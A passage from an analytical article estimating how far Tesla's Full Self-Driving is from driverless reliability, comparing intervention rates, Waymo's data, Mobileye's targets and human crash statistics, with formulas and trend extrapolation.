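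Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also object that illegal and careless driving strongly affects human crash statistics, and that a computer can't get drunk. In official figures, crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of US traffic deaths in 2024. Excluding those deaths but keeping all the miles raises the distance between deaths from 84 million miles to about 120 million. Distracted drivers were involved in about 29% of crashes in 2019, and excluding those crashes would also lengthen the distance between crashes by about 40%. A sober, attentive driver is therefore a harder standard than the average driver, but far less than 1,000 times harder.

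Mobileye's standing description of its method explains part of the difference between the two targets. The company proposes roughly the human time between failures as a "starting point" for regulators, and separately aims to make its own perception system as reliable as it can. The thousandfold target was for perception, which means detecting other road users and measuring their position and speed. Mobileye counts a perception error only if it inevitably leads to a crash. For driving policy, the choice of what to do next, its goal is never to cause a crash, and it relies on formal rules about safe distances, which it calls Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

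That target also favors Mobileye's design, which runs a camera system alongside a separate radar and lidar system. Mobileye wants to sell this design, so it has a reason to set a goal that one system can hardly reach. If each system misses one critical object in 10,000 and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same object only once in 100 million. Both will miss the same object more often if the same conditions defeat both systems, as heavy rain might.

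### Waymo's 30,000 miles

Another way to set a target is to use the disengagement rate a company had reached when it removed its safety drivers. Waymo's test cars drove 628,839 miles in California in 2020 with 21 disengagements, or one every 29,945 miles, according to The Robot Report. The rate was one every 13,219 miles in 2019 and, according to Waymo (2019), one every 11,017 miles in 2018. The argument is that about 30,000 miles per disengagement should be enough for other companies because it was enough for Waymo.

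The 30,000-mile figure doesn't fit the dates and places of Waymo's driverless launches. It comes from California, where Waymo's cars still had test drivers. Waymo first ran cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017, and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. TechYes notes that Waymo reported no driverless miles in California for 2021 either. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, at first only for its own employees.

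Waymo's test cars had more frequent disengagements in the year before it removed the drivers in San Francisco. In 2021 its California test cars drove 2.3 million miles with 292 disengagements, or about one every 8,000 miles, compared with about one every 30,000 miles in 2020. There is no sign that Waymo or any regulator ever used 30,000 miles as a threshold for removing drivers. When the 2020 numbers came out, Waymo said the rate "simply can't be predictive of real-world performance" because its tests covered different vehicles, software and settings, the Detroit News reported.

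Waymo's 2020 figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 21 events, with a 95% interval of about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. Its rival Cruise reported 28,520 miles per disengagement for the same year, according to The Robot Report. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, though the companies may not have counted the same kinds of events.

In *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, explains that Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover and counted only those where something bad would have followed. He thinks this is probably the right approach, because test drivers should feel free to take over at the slightest doubt. The 30,000 miles are therefore closer to miles between critical interventions than to miles between all takeovers, though Waymo used simulation afterward to identify the critical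 ones instead of relying on the driver's judgment in the moment.

Templeton also mentions that Waymo reported around 130,000 miles between takeovers that had prevented contact with something in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. This is more than four times the California number, and it is a better precedent because Waymo did drive there without anyone at the wheel. But it measures how Waymo's cars performed on wide, sunny suburban roads, not a minimum Waymo had set. A company that removes its drivers at 130,000 miles might have been ready at 60,000, or might have been taking a risk.

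### Musk's targets

Elon Musk has given several figures for how many times safer than a human driver a self-driving car would be, some as conditions for removing the supervisor and others as forecasts. In December 2015 he told Fortune (2015) that by full autonomy he meant a car less likely to have an accident than a person. In his second "master plan" for Tesla he said that the company would keep the "beta" label on Autopilot, its older, supervised driver-assist system, until the system was ten times safer than a human driver, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta until it is ten times safer*.

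The phrase "twice as good" began as a description of existing cars. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk* reports that Musk called the first version of Autopilot "almost twice as good as a person", based on the distance between crashes that set off an airbag. People were supervising those cars, so the comparison covers the system and its driver together. Futurism's *3 Takeaways From Elon Musk’s SXSW Talk (and One Song)* reports that in 2018 he predicted self-driving would be at least "a hundred to two hundred percent safer than a person" within about 18 months, which amounts to two or three times as safe.

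Musk gave his clearest threshold in December 2021. Before Tesla would consider the system ready, he said, the probability of injury should be two or three times lower than with a human driver, according to the transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*. People have a police-reported injury crash every 1.96 million miles, so the system would have to drive roughly 4 to 6 million miles between such crashes. Regulators might want more. Musk said on an earnings call that they could ask for 50, 100 or 1,000 percent safer, and that he didn't know which, according to Wilkins in *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Self-Driving Tech Already as Good as a Human*.

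People also credit Musk, from memory, with a target of one intervention per million miles, but no interview, post or earnings call in which he set that target has come to light. The closest remark is in the same podcast, where he said that "interventions per million miles" had been dropping dramatically. He was using a million miles as a unit of measurement, as in deaths per 100 million miles, and someone could easily have remembered it as a goal.

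A million miles between crashes would be a reasonable target. It is about twice as far as humans drive between police-reported crashes, which matches the lower end of what Musk asked for in 2021. A million miles between interventions is a much stricter target, because drivers also step in when the car would have avoided a crash by itself.

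## How many interventions would have ended in a crash?

The tracker's figure is about 1,950 miles per critical intervention, while most targets are based on crashes. To compare the two, we need to know how many of those interventions prevented a crash. Not all of them did, since some of the errors would have ended harmlessly.

### From interventions to crashes

Let *p* be the share of critical interventions that would have become crashes if the driver had done nothing. Drivers make one critical intervention every *M*_now miles, so they prevent *p*/*M*_now crashes per mile. Without a driver those crashes would happen, and the distance between them would be

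*M*_unsupervised ≈ *M*_now / *p*

With 2,000 miles between critical interventions, different values of *p* give very different results:

| Share of critical interventions that prevent a crash (*p*) | Miles per crash without a driver |
|---|---|
| 1 (all of them) | 2,000 |
| 0.1 (one in ten) | 20,000 |
| 0.01 (one in a hundred) | 200,000 |

The formula leaves out the crashes that happen even with a driver, because the driver missed the car's error, reacted too late or could have done nothing. They would happen without a driver too, so we have to add their rate:

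1/*M*_unsupervised = *p*/*M*_now + 1/*M*_supervised

Here *M*_supervised is the distance between crashes while a driver is supervising. Errors that the driver missed but that ended harmlessly need no correction, because they would also have ended harmlessly in an empty car. Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD on, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). With that value, the correction lowers the last row of the table only from 200,000 to 193,000 miles. The correction becomes important when *p* is very small, because most of the crashes are then ones the driver did not prevent.

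The formula has to use the same definition of a crash throughout, since *p* is larger if any contact counts than if only crashes that set off an airbag do. The formula also assumes that non-critical interventions prevent no crashes, and that drivers don't cause crashes by taking over, for example by braking so hard that the car behind hits them.

### Replaying the drive without the human

A company that records what its cars' sensors detect can estimate *p* by simulating what each car would have done next. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For each disengagement, Waymo took these steps:

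1. It gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and let the software drive on for a few seconds. It used the version that had been on the car at the time.
2. It checked whether the simulated car ever occupied the same space as another road user's recorded position.
3. If so, it replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checked again.
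4. It estimated how severe any remaining contact would have been.

The third step is necessary because people react to what the car does. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going. In the simulation the car continues to slow, and the car behind, which had no reason to brake in the real drive, runs into it. If the car had actually continued to slow, the driver behind would probably have slowed down too.

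The study found 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones. One of the actual contacts happened during a further 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag deployed or expected to deploy | 3 | 5 |

In nearly all of these events, another road user broke a rule or drove badly. In one simulation, Waymo's car had already stopped when a driver going the wrong way hit it at 29 mph. An intervention can therefore prevent a crash, and count toward *p*, even if the system made no mistake.

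More than 99.9% of all disengagements led to no simulated contact, so *p* was below 0.1%. Since there were 29 contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles, and most must have been routine. For critical interventions alone, *p* was much higher. Waymo reported a safety-relevant disengagement every 13,219 miles for its California test cars that year. At the same rate, the Arizona cars would have had about 460, and *p* would be 29 out of 460, or about 6%. If driving in Arizona was easier and led to fewer critical disengagements, *p* was even higher.

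The study also shows that the correction for crashes the driver doesn't prevent can be large. The simulated contacts alone come to one every 210,000 miles, but adding the actual ones gives one every 130,000. (This matches the figure for Chandler that Brad Templeton described as miles between takeovers that had prevented contact, so his figure probably includes contacts that did happen.)

Schwall and colleagues point out that some of the simulated contacts might not have happened in reality, and that a distracted driver could have turned a simulated near miss into a crash. Their model gave each road user one fixed response, although real people differ in how fast they react. Waymo was also testing its own cars with its own proprietary models.

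Later driving with nobody at the wheel provided a check on this estimate. In the first million such miles, in parts of California and Arizona, Victor, Kusano and colleagues counted 20 contacts, nine of which caused no damage. The rate from the Arizona study would have predicted about eight contacts. The difference is probably not due to chance, but harder streets in California or errors in the simulation might explain it. The prediction was closer for serious crashes. Two of the 20 contacts were comparable to crashes in which police filed a report and a vehicle needed a tow, and the rate of airbag-level events in Arizona would have predicted one or two. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, so it can now count its crashes directly.

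Tesla could replay FSD's interventions in the same way. For now, its robotaxis allow a cruder estimate. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in the nearly 2 million miles they drove without a safety monitor through September 2026, or about one every 80,000 miles. If their software made an error needing a critical intervention every 853 miles (the tracker's city figure for v14.3), *p* was at most about 1%. But the robotaxis run a modified version of FSD in limited areas, and people can take over remotely, so they may go much farther between such errors. If they go 8,000 miles between errors, *p* could be as high as 10%.

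### Why 2,700 interventions per crash doesn't give *p*

Roth divides Tesla's 5.3 million miles per major collision by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. *p* describes crashes that the driver prevented, which don't appear in any crash statistics. The crashes in Roth's ratio happened while a driver was supervising, and neither the system nor the driver prevented them, so *p* can't be taken as 1/2,700, or about 0.04%.

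Putting 1/2,700 into the simple formula gives 1,950 × 2,700, or about 5.3 million miles, which is the supervised figure Roth started from. Using the ratio as *p* therefore assumes that the car would crash no more often without its driver. Even with the correction, the result would be about 2.6 million miles, which would mean that drivers prevent only one major crash for each one that happens.

Knowing that a car goes 1,950 miles between critical interventions and 5.3 million miles between major crashes under supervision isn't enough to tell how often it would crash on its own. If every critical intervention prevented a major crash, the unsupervised car would have one every 1,950 miles, and drivers would be preventing all but about one in 2,700 of those crashes. If only one critical intervention in a thousand prevented a major crash, the unsupervised car would go about 1.4 million miles between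 them.

Electrek reported that people were driving about 29 million miles a day on FSD in late April 2026. At the two rates in Roth's ratio, they would have had five or six major collisions and made about 15,000 critical interventions a day. If 1% of those interventions prevented a crash of some kind, removing the drivers would have added about 150 crashes a day.

The ratio also varies with the road. From January to September 2026, Teslas using driver assistance had 414 crashes with airbag deployment off the highway and 536 on it, according to Motorhead. About 42% of FSD miles are off the highway, so these crashes were roughly as frequent per mile on both kinds of road. By the estimates from the tracker, however, critical interventions are eight or nine times as frequent in cities as on highways. There are therefore far more interventions per airbag crash in cities, perhaps because errors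 at low speed are easier to catch and less likely to set off an airbag. (The highway crashes may include some on Tesla's older Autopilot, which would exaggerate the contrast.)

It's easy to make the same mistake with data from California's test fleets. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, cite two analyses of early reports, which found that 0.8% and 0.5% of disengagements led to a crash. Those crashes happened despite the takeover, so these percentages aren't estimates of *p* either. From 2015 to 2019, Waymo's test cars had 15 reported crashes per million miles and Cruise's had 67, against about 4.4 for US passenger cars. Song and colleagues write that the test cars' rates don't reflect the true safety of the automated systems, because human operators were still intervening.

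### What Tesla's collision figures compare

Tesla reports 5.3 million miles per major collision for FSD, about eight times the 660,000 miles it gives for the average US driver. It defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A collision counts toward FSD's total if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver took over just before the crash.

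To calculate the US average, Tesla divides the government's estimate of total miles driven by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. It chose these crashes because they are closest in severity to its own major collisions. About 72% of the crashes in NHTSA's broader sample for 2023 damaged only property, and fatal crashes are a small subset of the serious ones. Tesla acknowledges that unreported crashes, sample sizes and differences between fleets could make the average too high or too low.

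Tesla considers a comparison within its own fleet more direct, because the same equipment records both groups. In its European filing, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD on than in manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The reduction is smallest on local streets.

The safety researcher Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, examined an earlier edition of the figures, from November 2025. He objects that the US average includes crashes in which a car needed a tow but no airbag went off, while Tesla's own count leaves them out. He also objects that the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks many safety features of a new Tesla. He calculates that FSD's advantage on highways shrinks from 5.9 times to 1.8 times when it is compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. He also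 notes that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, and that NHTSA's reporting rule covers the 30 seconds before a crash instead of five.

Koopman thinks people tend to use FSD on easier miles. Tesla's filing supports part of this, since highways made up 63% of FSD miles in 2025 but only 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. But road type has only a modest effect on the overall comparison. Koopman quotes Tesla's US averages as 1.5 million miles per major collision on highways and 505,000 elsewhere. At those rates, a driver with FSD's mix of roads would go about 20% farther between collisions than one with the manual mix, without being any safer on either kind of road. The age and equipment of the cars matter more than road type. Tesla also says it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that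 its results are associations, not estimates of what FSD causes.

Tesla also presented these comparisons to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to a Reuters review described in Stan's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (2026). The review found that independent traffic-safety researchers considered the comparisons misleading. Two US senators asked NHTSA to examine the statistics, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

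Even a perfect comparison would measure only how safe FSD is with a driver watching. In its filing, Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, and says that judging FSD's safety solely by how it performs maneuvers would be "a fundamental mischaracterization". That is a reasonable defense of a supervised product, but it means that the 5.3 million miles can be used in the formula only as *M*_supervised, not as *M*_unsupervised.

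### How trust changes the count

Needless takeovers by nervous drivers affect *p* as well as *M*_now. Zhao and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which neither the driver nor the car notices a dangerous situation, it ends well by luck, and nobody records it. As a system improves, its drivers are likely to become less aware of their surroundings and slower to believe that they need to take over.

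Suppose a car makes 40 dangerous errors in 100,000 miles, and a tenth of them would end in a crash if nobody corrected them. Nervous new owners correct 36 of the errors and also take over 14 times when nothing is wrong. A year later they trust the car, so they correct only 24 errors and take over needlessly once. They consider all these takeovers critical.

| Per 100,000 miles, same software | Nervous owners | Trusting owners |
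|---|---|---|
| Critical interventions | 50 | 25 |
| Miles per critical intervention | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Crashes prevented | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Crashes that happen anyway | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Crashes if nobody supervised | 4 | 4 |

Miles per critical intervention have doubled although the software is the same, and there are now four times as many crashes. The value of *p* has changed as well, from 7.2% to 9.6%, because fewer of the interventions are needless. The simple formula gives about 28,000 miles between unsupervised crashes for the nervous owners and 42,000 for the trusting ones. Once we add the crashes that happened anyway, both come to 25,000, which is correct. (The example assumes that drivers are as likely to catch an error that would cause a crash as one that wouldn't.)

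A rising figure on the tracker could therefore reflect better software, more trusting drivers or both. Crash counts from the same drivers would help separate the two, but the volunteers drive too few miles to have many crashes. Zhao and colleagues also warn that if people treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, companies have an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety.

### How closely people watch

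In studies of the 2015 to 2017 reports, summarized by Song and colleagues, test drivers in California took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to take control after the car alerted them to a failure. That is faster than the 1.13 seconds an average car driver takes to brake. Researchers expected the test drivers to react more slowly as they came to trust the cars. An owner using FSD has a harder task when the car makes a mistake without alerting them, because they have to notice the mistake before reacting.

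Waymo chose test drivers with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expected these drivers to avoid collisions better than people in a normal driving role. Ordinary owners would probably catch fewer of the system's errors.

The driver-monitoring data in Tesla's European filing are more reassuring. FSD made 513 million lane changes in North America in about two months of late 2025. The car had warned the driver to pay attention in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them, though that is still about 13 million. On highways, Tesla's monitoring system detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per thousand miles with FSD on and 1.34 in manual driving. But drivers decide when to switch FSD on, so the two groups of trips may differ in other ways.

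Tesla also tracked where drivers looked before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. Before moving right, 91.8% of those using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 81.4% of those driving manually. The drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check. None of these measurements shows how often a driver would catch a sudden error in time, since a person can look at the road and still be slow to realize that the car won't stop.

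Crash investigations provide evidence that some drivers are inattentive, but not of how many. In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and identified 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. It discussed this pattern in connection with drivers who weren't engaged in driving. To calculate the share of the system's errors that drivers miss, we would also need to know how many times a driver saw the obstacle and braked.

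## How large is the gap, in orders of magnitude?

Published estimates of the reliability gap differ by more than three orders of magnitude, from a factor of about 8 to a factor of more than 10,000. Some people compare Tesla's software with Waymo's, and others compare it with human drivers. They also disagree about how far a Tesla now drives between interventions.

### Tesla against Waymo

Dominik Roth's estimate is the easiest to check, because he published his code. He assumes that Waymo removed its safety drivers when it reached 30,000 city miles between disengagements, though Waymo never used that threshold. To compare this with the tracker's figure for all roads, 1,950 miles, he divides it by the city share of the tracker's miles, which he puts at 62.5%, and gets 48,000 miles. That is 24.6 times the tracker's figure, a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude.

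The first division is correct only if highways produce no disengagements. A car that drives 48,000 miles, 62.5% of them in cities, covers 30,000 city miles, enough for one disengagement. It also covers 18,000 highway miles, on which Roth's method allows none. In general,

1/*M*_all = *c*/*M*_city + (1 − *c*)/*M*_highway

where *c* is the city share of miles. The result is 48,000 only if *M*_highway is infinite, and Teslas do need critical interventions on highways. On v14.3 they need one about every 7,300 highway miles, 8.6 times the city distance. If the same ratio held for Waymo's cars, Roth's target would fall to 45,000 miles and the gap to 23. Even if highways were as hard as cities, the gap would still be 15.

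Roth's city share causes a larger error, since the share can't be above 49% for v14.3. Comparing city miles with city miles avoids this error because it doesn't require the share. Dividing 30,000 by v14.3's 853 city miles gives 35, and dividing by v14.2's 696 gives 43. Roth's 24.6 is therefore too low for his own target, but by less than a quarter of an order of magnitude.

Roth also compares all of Waymo's reported disengagements with only the critical ones on the tracker. If some of the 21 disengagements Waymo reported for 2020 weren't critical, its cars went more than 30,000 miles between critical ones, and the gap is larger. For example, if a third were critical, the distance would be 90,000 miles and the city gap would be a factor of about 105. The real error is probably smaller than in this example, because Waymo had already used simulation to exclude takeovers that would have ended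 harmlessly.

Counting every takeover by Tesla drivers would make the comparison worse, because Waymo's figure of 30,000 miles excludes routine takeovers. Drivers on v14.3 disengage on 35.5% of their drives, which at about 18 miles a drive means roughly once every 50 miles. Waymo's figure is about 600 times that distance. But when Waymo's study of its Arizona driving in 2019 included routine takeovers, its test cars had at least one disengagement every 210 miles, only about four times Tesla's distance.

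The size of the gap also depends on which year and place are used for Waymo. Its California test cars went about 8,000 miles between disengagements in 2021, the year before it began driverless rides in San Francisco, which would put Tesla's city gap at a factor of 9. In Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, the comparable figure was about 130,000 miles, for a gap of about 150. Electrek gave Waymo 95,000 miles between interventions in 2024, for a gap of about 110. Because Waymo was already running driverless taxis by then, that last ratio shows how far Tesla is behind Waymo, which may be farther than Tesla has to go before it can remove its own drivers.

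*Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, a January 2026 post in Daniel Reeves's newsletter AGI Friday, also compares Tesla with Waymo, whose cars already drive themselves. Reeves takes 13,000 miles as a "high upper bound" on the distance between safety-critical interventions with FSD. That was the record at the time, and it ended when David Moss, the lidar salesman, had to take over on a snowy road. For Waymo, Reeves asks how often a human supervisor would have stepped in, including for near misses, such as when another driver swerves to avoid a Waymo's mistake. He thinks it would take "pretty weird assumptions" to get as low as 100,000 miles between interventions. Dividing 100,000 by 13,000 gives a gap of at least a factor of 7.7, or 0.9 orders of magnitude.

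Reeves chose both numbers to favor Tesla, so the factor of 7.7 is meant as a minimum. It is a weak minimum because it uses a record, which is far above the average and can only rise. Moss's later run of 20,000 miles, which Richman reported, lowers the minimum to 5 even if the software is no better. With the tracker's average of 1,950 miles instead of the record, Reeves's method gives a factor of at least 51.

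His figure for Waymo is also less certain than he suggests. In their first million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 20 contacts, or one every 50,000 miles. A supervisor couldn't have prevented all of those, but would also have stepped in for some near misses. A supervised Waymo of that period might therefore have gone well under 100,000 miles between interventions, even though Waymo was already driving without a supervisor.

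### Tesla against human drivers

Brad Templeton suggested in a January 2026 Forbes column that Tesla may only need to get 20 times better. The forum post *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla* quotes the passage, in which Templeton mentions Musk's wish for cars twice as good as human drivers and says people go 500,000 miles between police-reported crashes and about 150,000 between minor ones. He doesn't say there how far a Tesla goes now, but a gap of 20 times implies 7,500 miles if the target is 150,000, and 25,000 miles if it is 500,000. Those figures double if Tesla has to be twice as good as people. All of them are well above the tracker's 1,950 miles.

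Templeton's next example fits the tracker better. He writes that people see a car make 200 perfect drives in a row and think it is almost ready, when it is only 1% of the way there, a gap of a factor of 100. At ten miles a drive, 200 drives is 2,000 miles, close to the tracker's average. A hundred times that is 200,000 miles, not far from his figure for minor crashes. He also allows that Tesla's internal software could be much better than the public version. He points out that a supervised car that is 99.9% of the way there looks much the same to outsiders as one that is 0.1% of the way there, though the two are three orders of magnitude apart. He probably meant his figure of 20 as a hopeful guess.

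Tesla's head of FSD, Ashok Elluswamy, has set a stricter standard. Electrek reports him as saying that to drive unsupervised, Tesla's miles per critical intervention must be the "equivalent of human miles between collision", which Electrek gives as 700,000. The tracker showed 489 miles in early 2025, which left a gap of a factor of about 1,400, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. At 1,950 miles, the gap is a factor of about 360, or 2.6 orders. This standard treats every critical intervention as a collision. If only one in ten critical interventions would have been a collision, a car could match human drivers at 70,000 miles between critical interventions.

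Electrek's (2025) own guess, in a review of the v14 release notes, was that Tesla would probably need about ten times v14's performance. Electrek had expected v14 to go 800 to 1,200 miles between critical disengagements, so a tenfold improvement would bring it to roughly 8,000 to 12,000 miles. That is far below 700,000 miles, and below every target the other estimates use.

In his talk at CES in January 2025, Amnon Shashua of Mobileye put Tesla's mean time between failures at 5 to 10 hours, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. He attributed this to Tesla's strategy of covering as many kinds of road as possible at low cost and improving reliability later, while Waymo did the reverse. The figure he derived for human drivers in 2021, 50,000 hours, is 5,000 to 10,000 times as long, a gap of 3.7 to 4 orders of magnitude.

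Mobileye sells a competing supervised system, but Shashua's figure for Tesla wasn't unreasonable. At 20 mph, 5 to 10 hours is 100 to 200 miles, and the tracker had v12.5 at 183 miles between critical disengagements. The figure was out of date for v13, which would have needed to average at least 49 mph to cover its 489 miles within 10 hours. At 20 mph, v14 takes about 98 hours to cover its 1,950 miles, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 510. If Shashua hadn't mistakenly halved for fault, the target would be 25,000 hours and the gap a factor of about 260.

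The highest estimate, a factor of more than 10,000, takes one intervention per million miles as the target and assumes that Teslas now need more than one per 100 miles. That current rate is about right if every kind of takeover counts. Early data for v12.5 showed 44 miles between all disengagements and 331 between critical ones, according to Electrek. But the million-mile target is twice the distance human drivers travel between police-reported crashes, so the estimate equates correcting a wrong lane with preventing a crash serious enough for a police report. If only critical interventions count, the gap is again a factor of about 510.

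### One present distance for all of them

Much of the disagreement disappears if everyone uses the same figure for how far a Tesla now drives between interventions. The last column of this table divides each target by the tracker's figure of 1,950 miles.

| Estimate | Miles required | Miles now | Published or implied gap | Gap with 1,950 miles now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Friday | At least 100,000 | At most 13,000 | At least 8 | At least 51 |
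| Templeton | 150,000 or 500,000 | Not given | About 20 | 77 or 256 |
| Roth | 48,000 | 1,950 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Elluswamy's standard, early 2025 | 700,000 | 489 | About 1,400 | 359 |
| Shashua, at 20 mph | 1 million | 100 to 200 | 5,000 to 10,000 | 513 |
| One intervention per million miles | 1 million | Under 100 | Over 10,000 | 513 |

The original estimates span a factor of about 1,300, or 3.1 orders of magnitude. If they all start from the same figure for present performance, they range from about 25 to about 510, a factor of 21, or 1.3 orders. So more than half of the spread, in orders of magnitude, comes from differences in that figure. Reeves used a record, Shashua's figure fits older software, and the highest estimate includes harmless corrections.

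### Gaps from crash counts

Crash rates can be compared without deciding how much an intervention should count. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for the average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. If human drivers instead crash once every 500,000 miles, the robotaxis crashed eight to nine times as often. These gaps are only 0.6 and 0.9 orders of magnitude.

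Most of those robotaxis had a safety monitor aboard who may have prevented other crashes, so the figures could understate the gap for an unsupervised car. They could also overstate it, because the human figure of 500,000 miles per crash leaves out unreported crashes. The robotaxis that later drove without a monitor crashed about once every 80,000 miles, by Motorhead's count. That puts the gap at a factor of about 3 against all human crashes and about 6 against police-reported ones. The rate is based on only 24 crashes, so it could easily be off by half.

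Whether the result also applies to private Teslas depends on how similar their software is to the robotaxis'. In July 2025 Elias Martinez, who runs the tracker, told Fortune that the robotaxis seemed to perform much like the public version of FSD, since both made mistakes such as driving in the wrong lane. If that is still true, most critical interventions don't prevent crashes, and the gap in crashes is much smaller than the gap in interventions. But if the robotaxis have since become much better than customers' cars, we can't infer much about those cars from the robotaxis' crash rate.

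### The gap for five targets

The table gives log₁₀ *G*, where 0 means no gap, for five targets and three current distances. The first column uses the tracker's figure, rounded to 2,000 miles. The second uses 20,000 miles, the distance between crashes if one critical intervention in ten prevents a crash. The third uses the 50,000 miles that Electrek estimated for v15, as Faisal reports.

| Required miles between failures | 2,000 now | 20,000 now | 50,000 now |
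|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 (Roth's target from Waymo) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 150,000 (human, minor crash) | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 500,000 (human, police-reported crash) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 million (twice as good) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 million (human, death) | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The gap shrinks by one order of magnitude if one critical intervention in ten prevents a crash, and by two if one in a hundred does. It shrinks by 1.4 orders if we accept Tesla's claim for v15. It grows by one order if we replace Roth's target with the distance people drive between police-reported crashes, and by only another 0.3 if we also require cars to be twice as good as people.

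Some of the cells compare distances between disengagements with distances between crashes. Roth's 48,000 miles are a distance between disengagements, so they belong with the first and third columns. The next three targets are distances between crashes and belong with the second column. To compare v15 with them, we have to convert its interventions into crashes. If one in ten interventions would otherwise have been a crash, v15 would go 500,000 miles between crashes. That would match human drivers on police-reported crashes and leave a gap of 0.3 orders of magnitude if the target is twice as good as human drivers.

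The bottom row exaggerates the gap, because most crashes don't kill anyone. Reeves's final test for Tesla is whether private owners can nap or read in their cars and die no more than once every 100 million miles. About one police-reported crash in 170 is fatal. If the same were true of a Tesla that crashed every 20,000 miles without a supervisor, it would have a fatal crash about every 3.4 million miles. The gap would then be a factor of about 29, or 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 3.7. An unsupervised car might have a different mix of crashes, though, with more low-speed scrapes or more high-speed failures to stop.

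The v15 figure of 50,000 miles is the least certain of the three starting points because its baseline is missing and, as Nedelea reports, the first build went to early-access users. Early-access users also produced the v14.1 spike, which was more than five times the v14.2 figure. If the first v15 results are too high by the same factor, they will make the gap look 0.75 orders of magnitude smaller than it is.

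Three other choices affect the gap but don't appear in the table:

- Counting every disengagement instead of only critical ones added 0.8 or 0.9 orders of magnitude on the 2024 builds. On v14.3 it adds about 1.5, because critical interventions have become rarer much faster than other takeovers.
- Using the 20,000-mile record instead of the average removes one order.
- Using v14.3's city figure instead of its figure for all roads adds 0.3. The difference may have been greater with earlier software. In January 2025 Fortune reported only 40 city miles between critical interventions for v13, against 724 on highways, although Roth's later data show 217 city miles for v13.2.

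### What better data would settle

Tesla could settle several of these disagreements by publishing data it has or could produce. Its fleet's average distance between critical interventions, by road type and software version, would replace both the volunteers' figures and the records. Tesla could also replay a sample of interventions in simulation, as Waymo did, to find out whether one in ten or one in a hundred would have ended in a crash.

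Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had Tesla's data. Roth and Elluswamy both count critical interventions, but their targets of 48,000 and 700,000 miles between them are 1.2 orders of magnitude apart. Roth's target is the reliability at which he thinks another company removed its drivers, while Elluswamy's would make critical interventions as rare as collisions by human drivers. Both standards are reasonable, and no measurement of Tesla's cars can show which one a regulator should use.

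What counts as a failure also depends on who is asking. An operator also has to care about cars that get stuck, so its count should include some non-critical interventions, which makes the gap larger than the table shows. A passenger may care mainly about serious injury, in which case the number of harmless stops matters very little. Someone who agrees with Shashua's 2021 argument that robotaxis must be a thousand times better than people would add three orders of magnitude to the million-mile row.

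## Can past improvement be extended to a date?

To turn a reliability gap into a date, people usually plot the logarithm of miles per intervention against time, draw a straight line through the points and see when it reaches the target. A straight line on such a plot means that the distance between interventions grows by the same percentage every year:

ln *M*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*

Here *t* is the time in years and *b* is the slope. *M* doubles every *d* = 0.693/*b* years, so closing a gap of *G* takes log₂ *G* doublings, or *d* × log₂ *G* years. At one doubling a year, a gap of 1,000 takes about ten years to close. If the gap is actually 2,000, it takes about 11 years, but if the gap is 1,000 and *M* doubles only every two years, it takes about 20. An error in the growth rate therefore changes the estimated wait more than an error of the same proportion in the gap.

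### Roth's line to 2031

Dominik Roth fitted such a line to his six tracker figures, which run from 128 miles on version 10.12.2 to 1,950 for all of version 14. To make recent progress count most, he halved the weight of each point with each step back from the latest. The slope was 0.714 a year, which means a doubling every 0.97 years. His target of 48,000 miles is 24.6 times the present figure, or 4.6 doublings away. At that rate, the line reaches the target about four and a half years from early 2026, around 2031.

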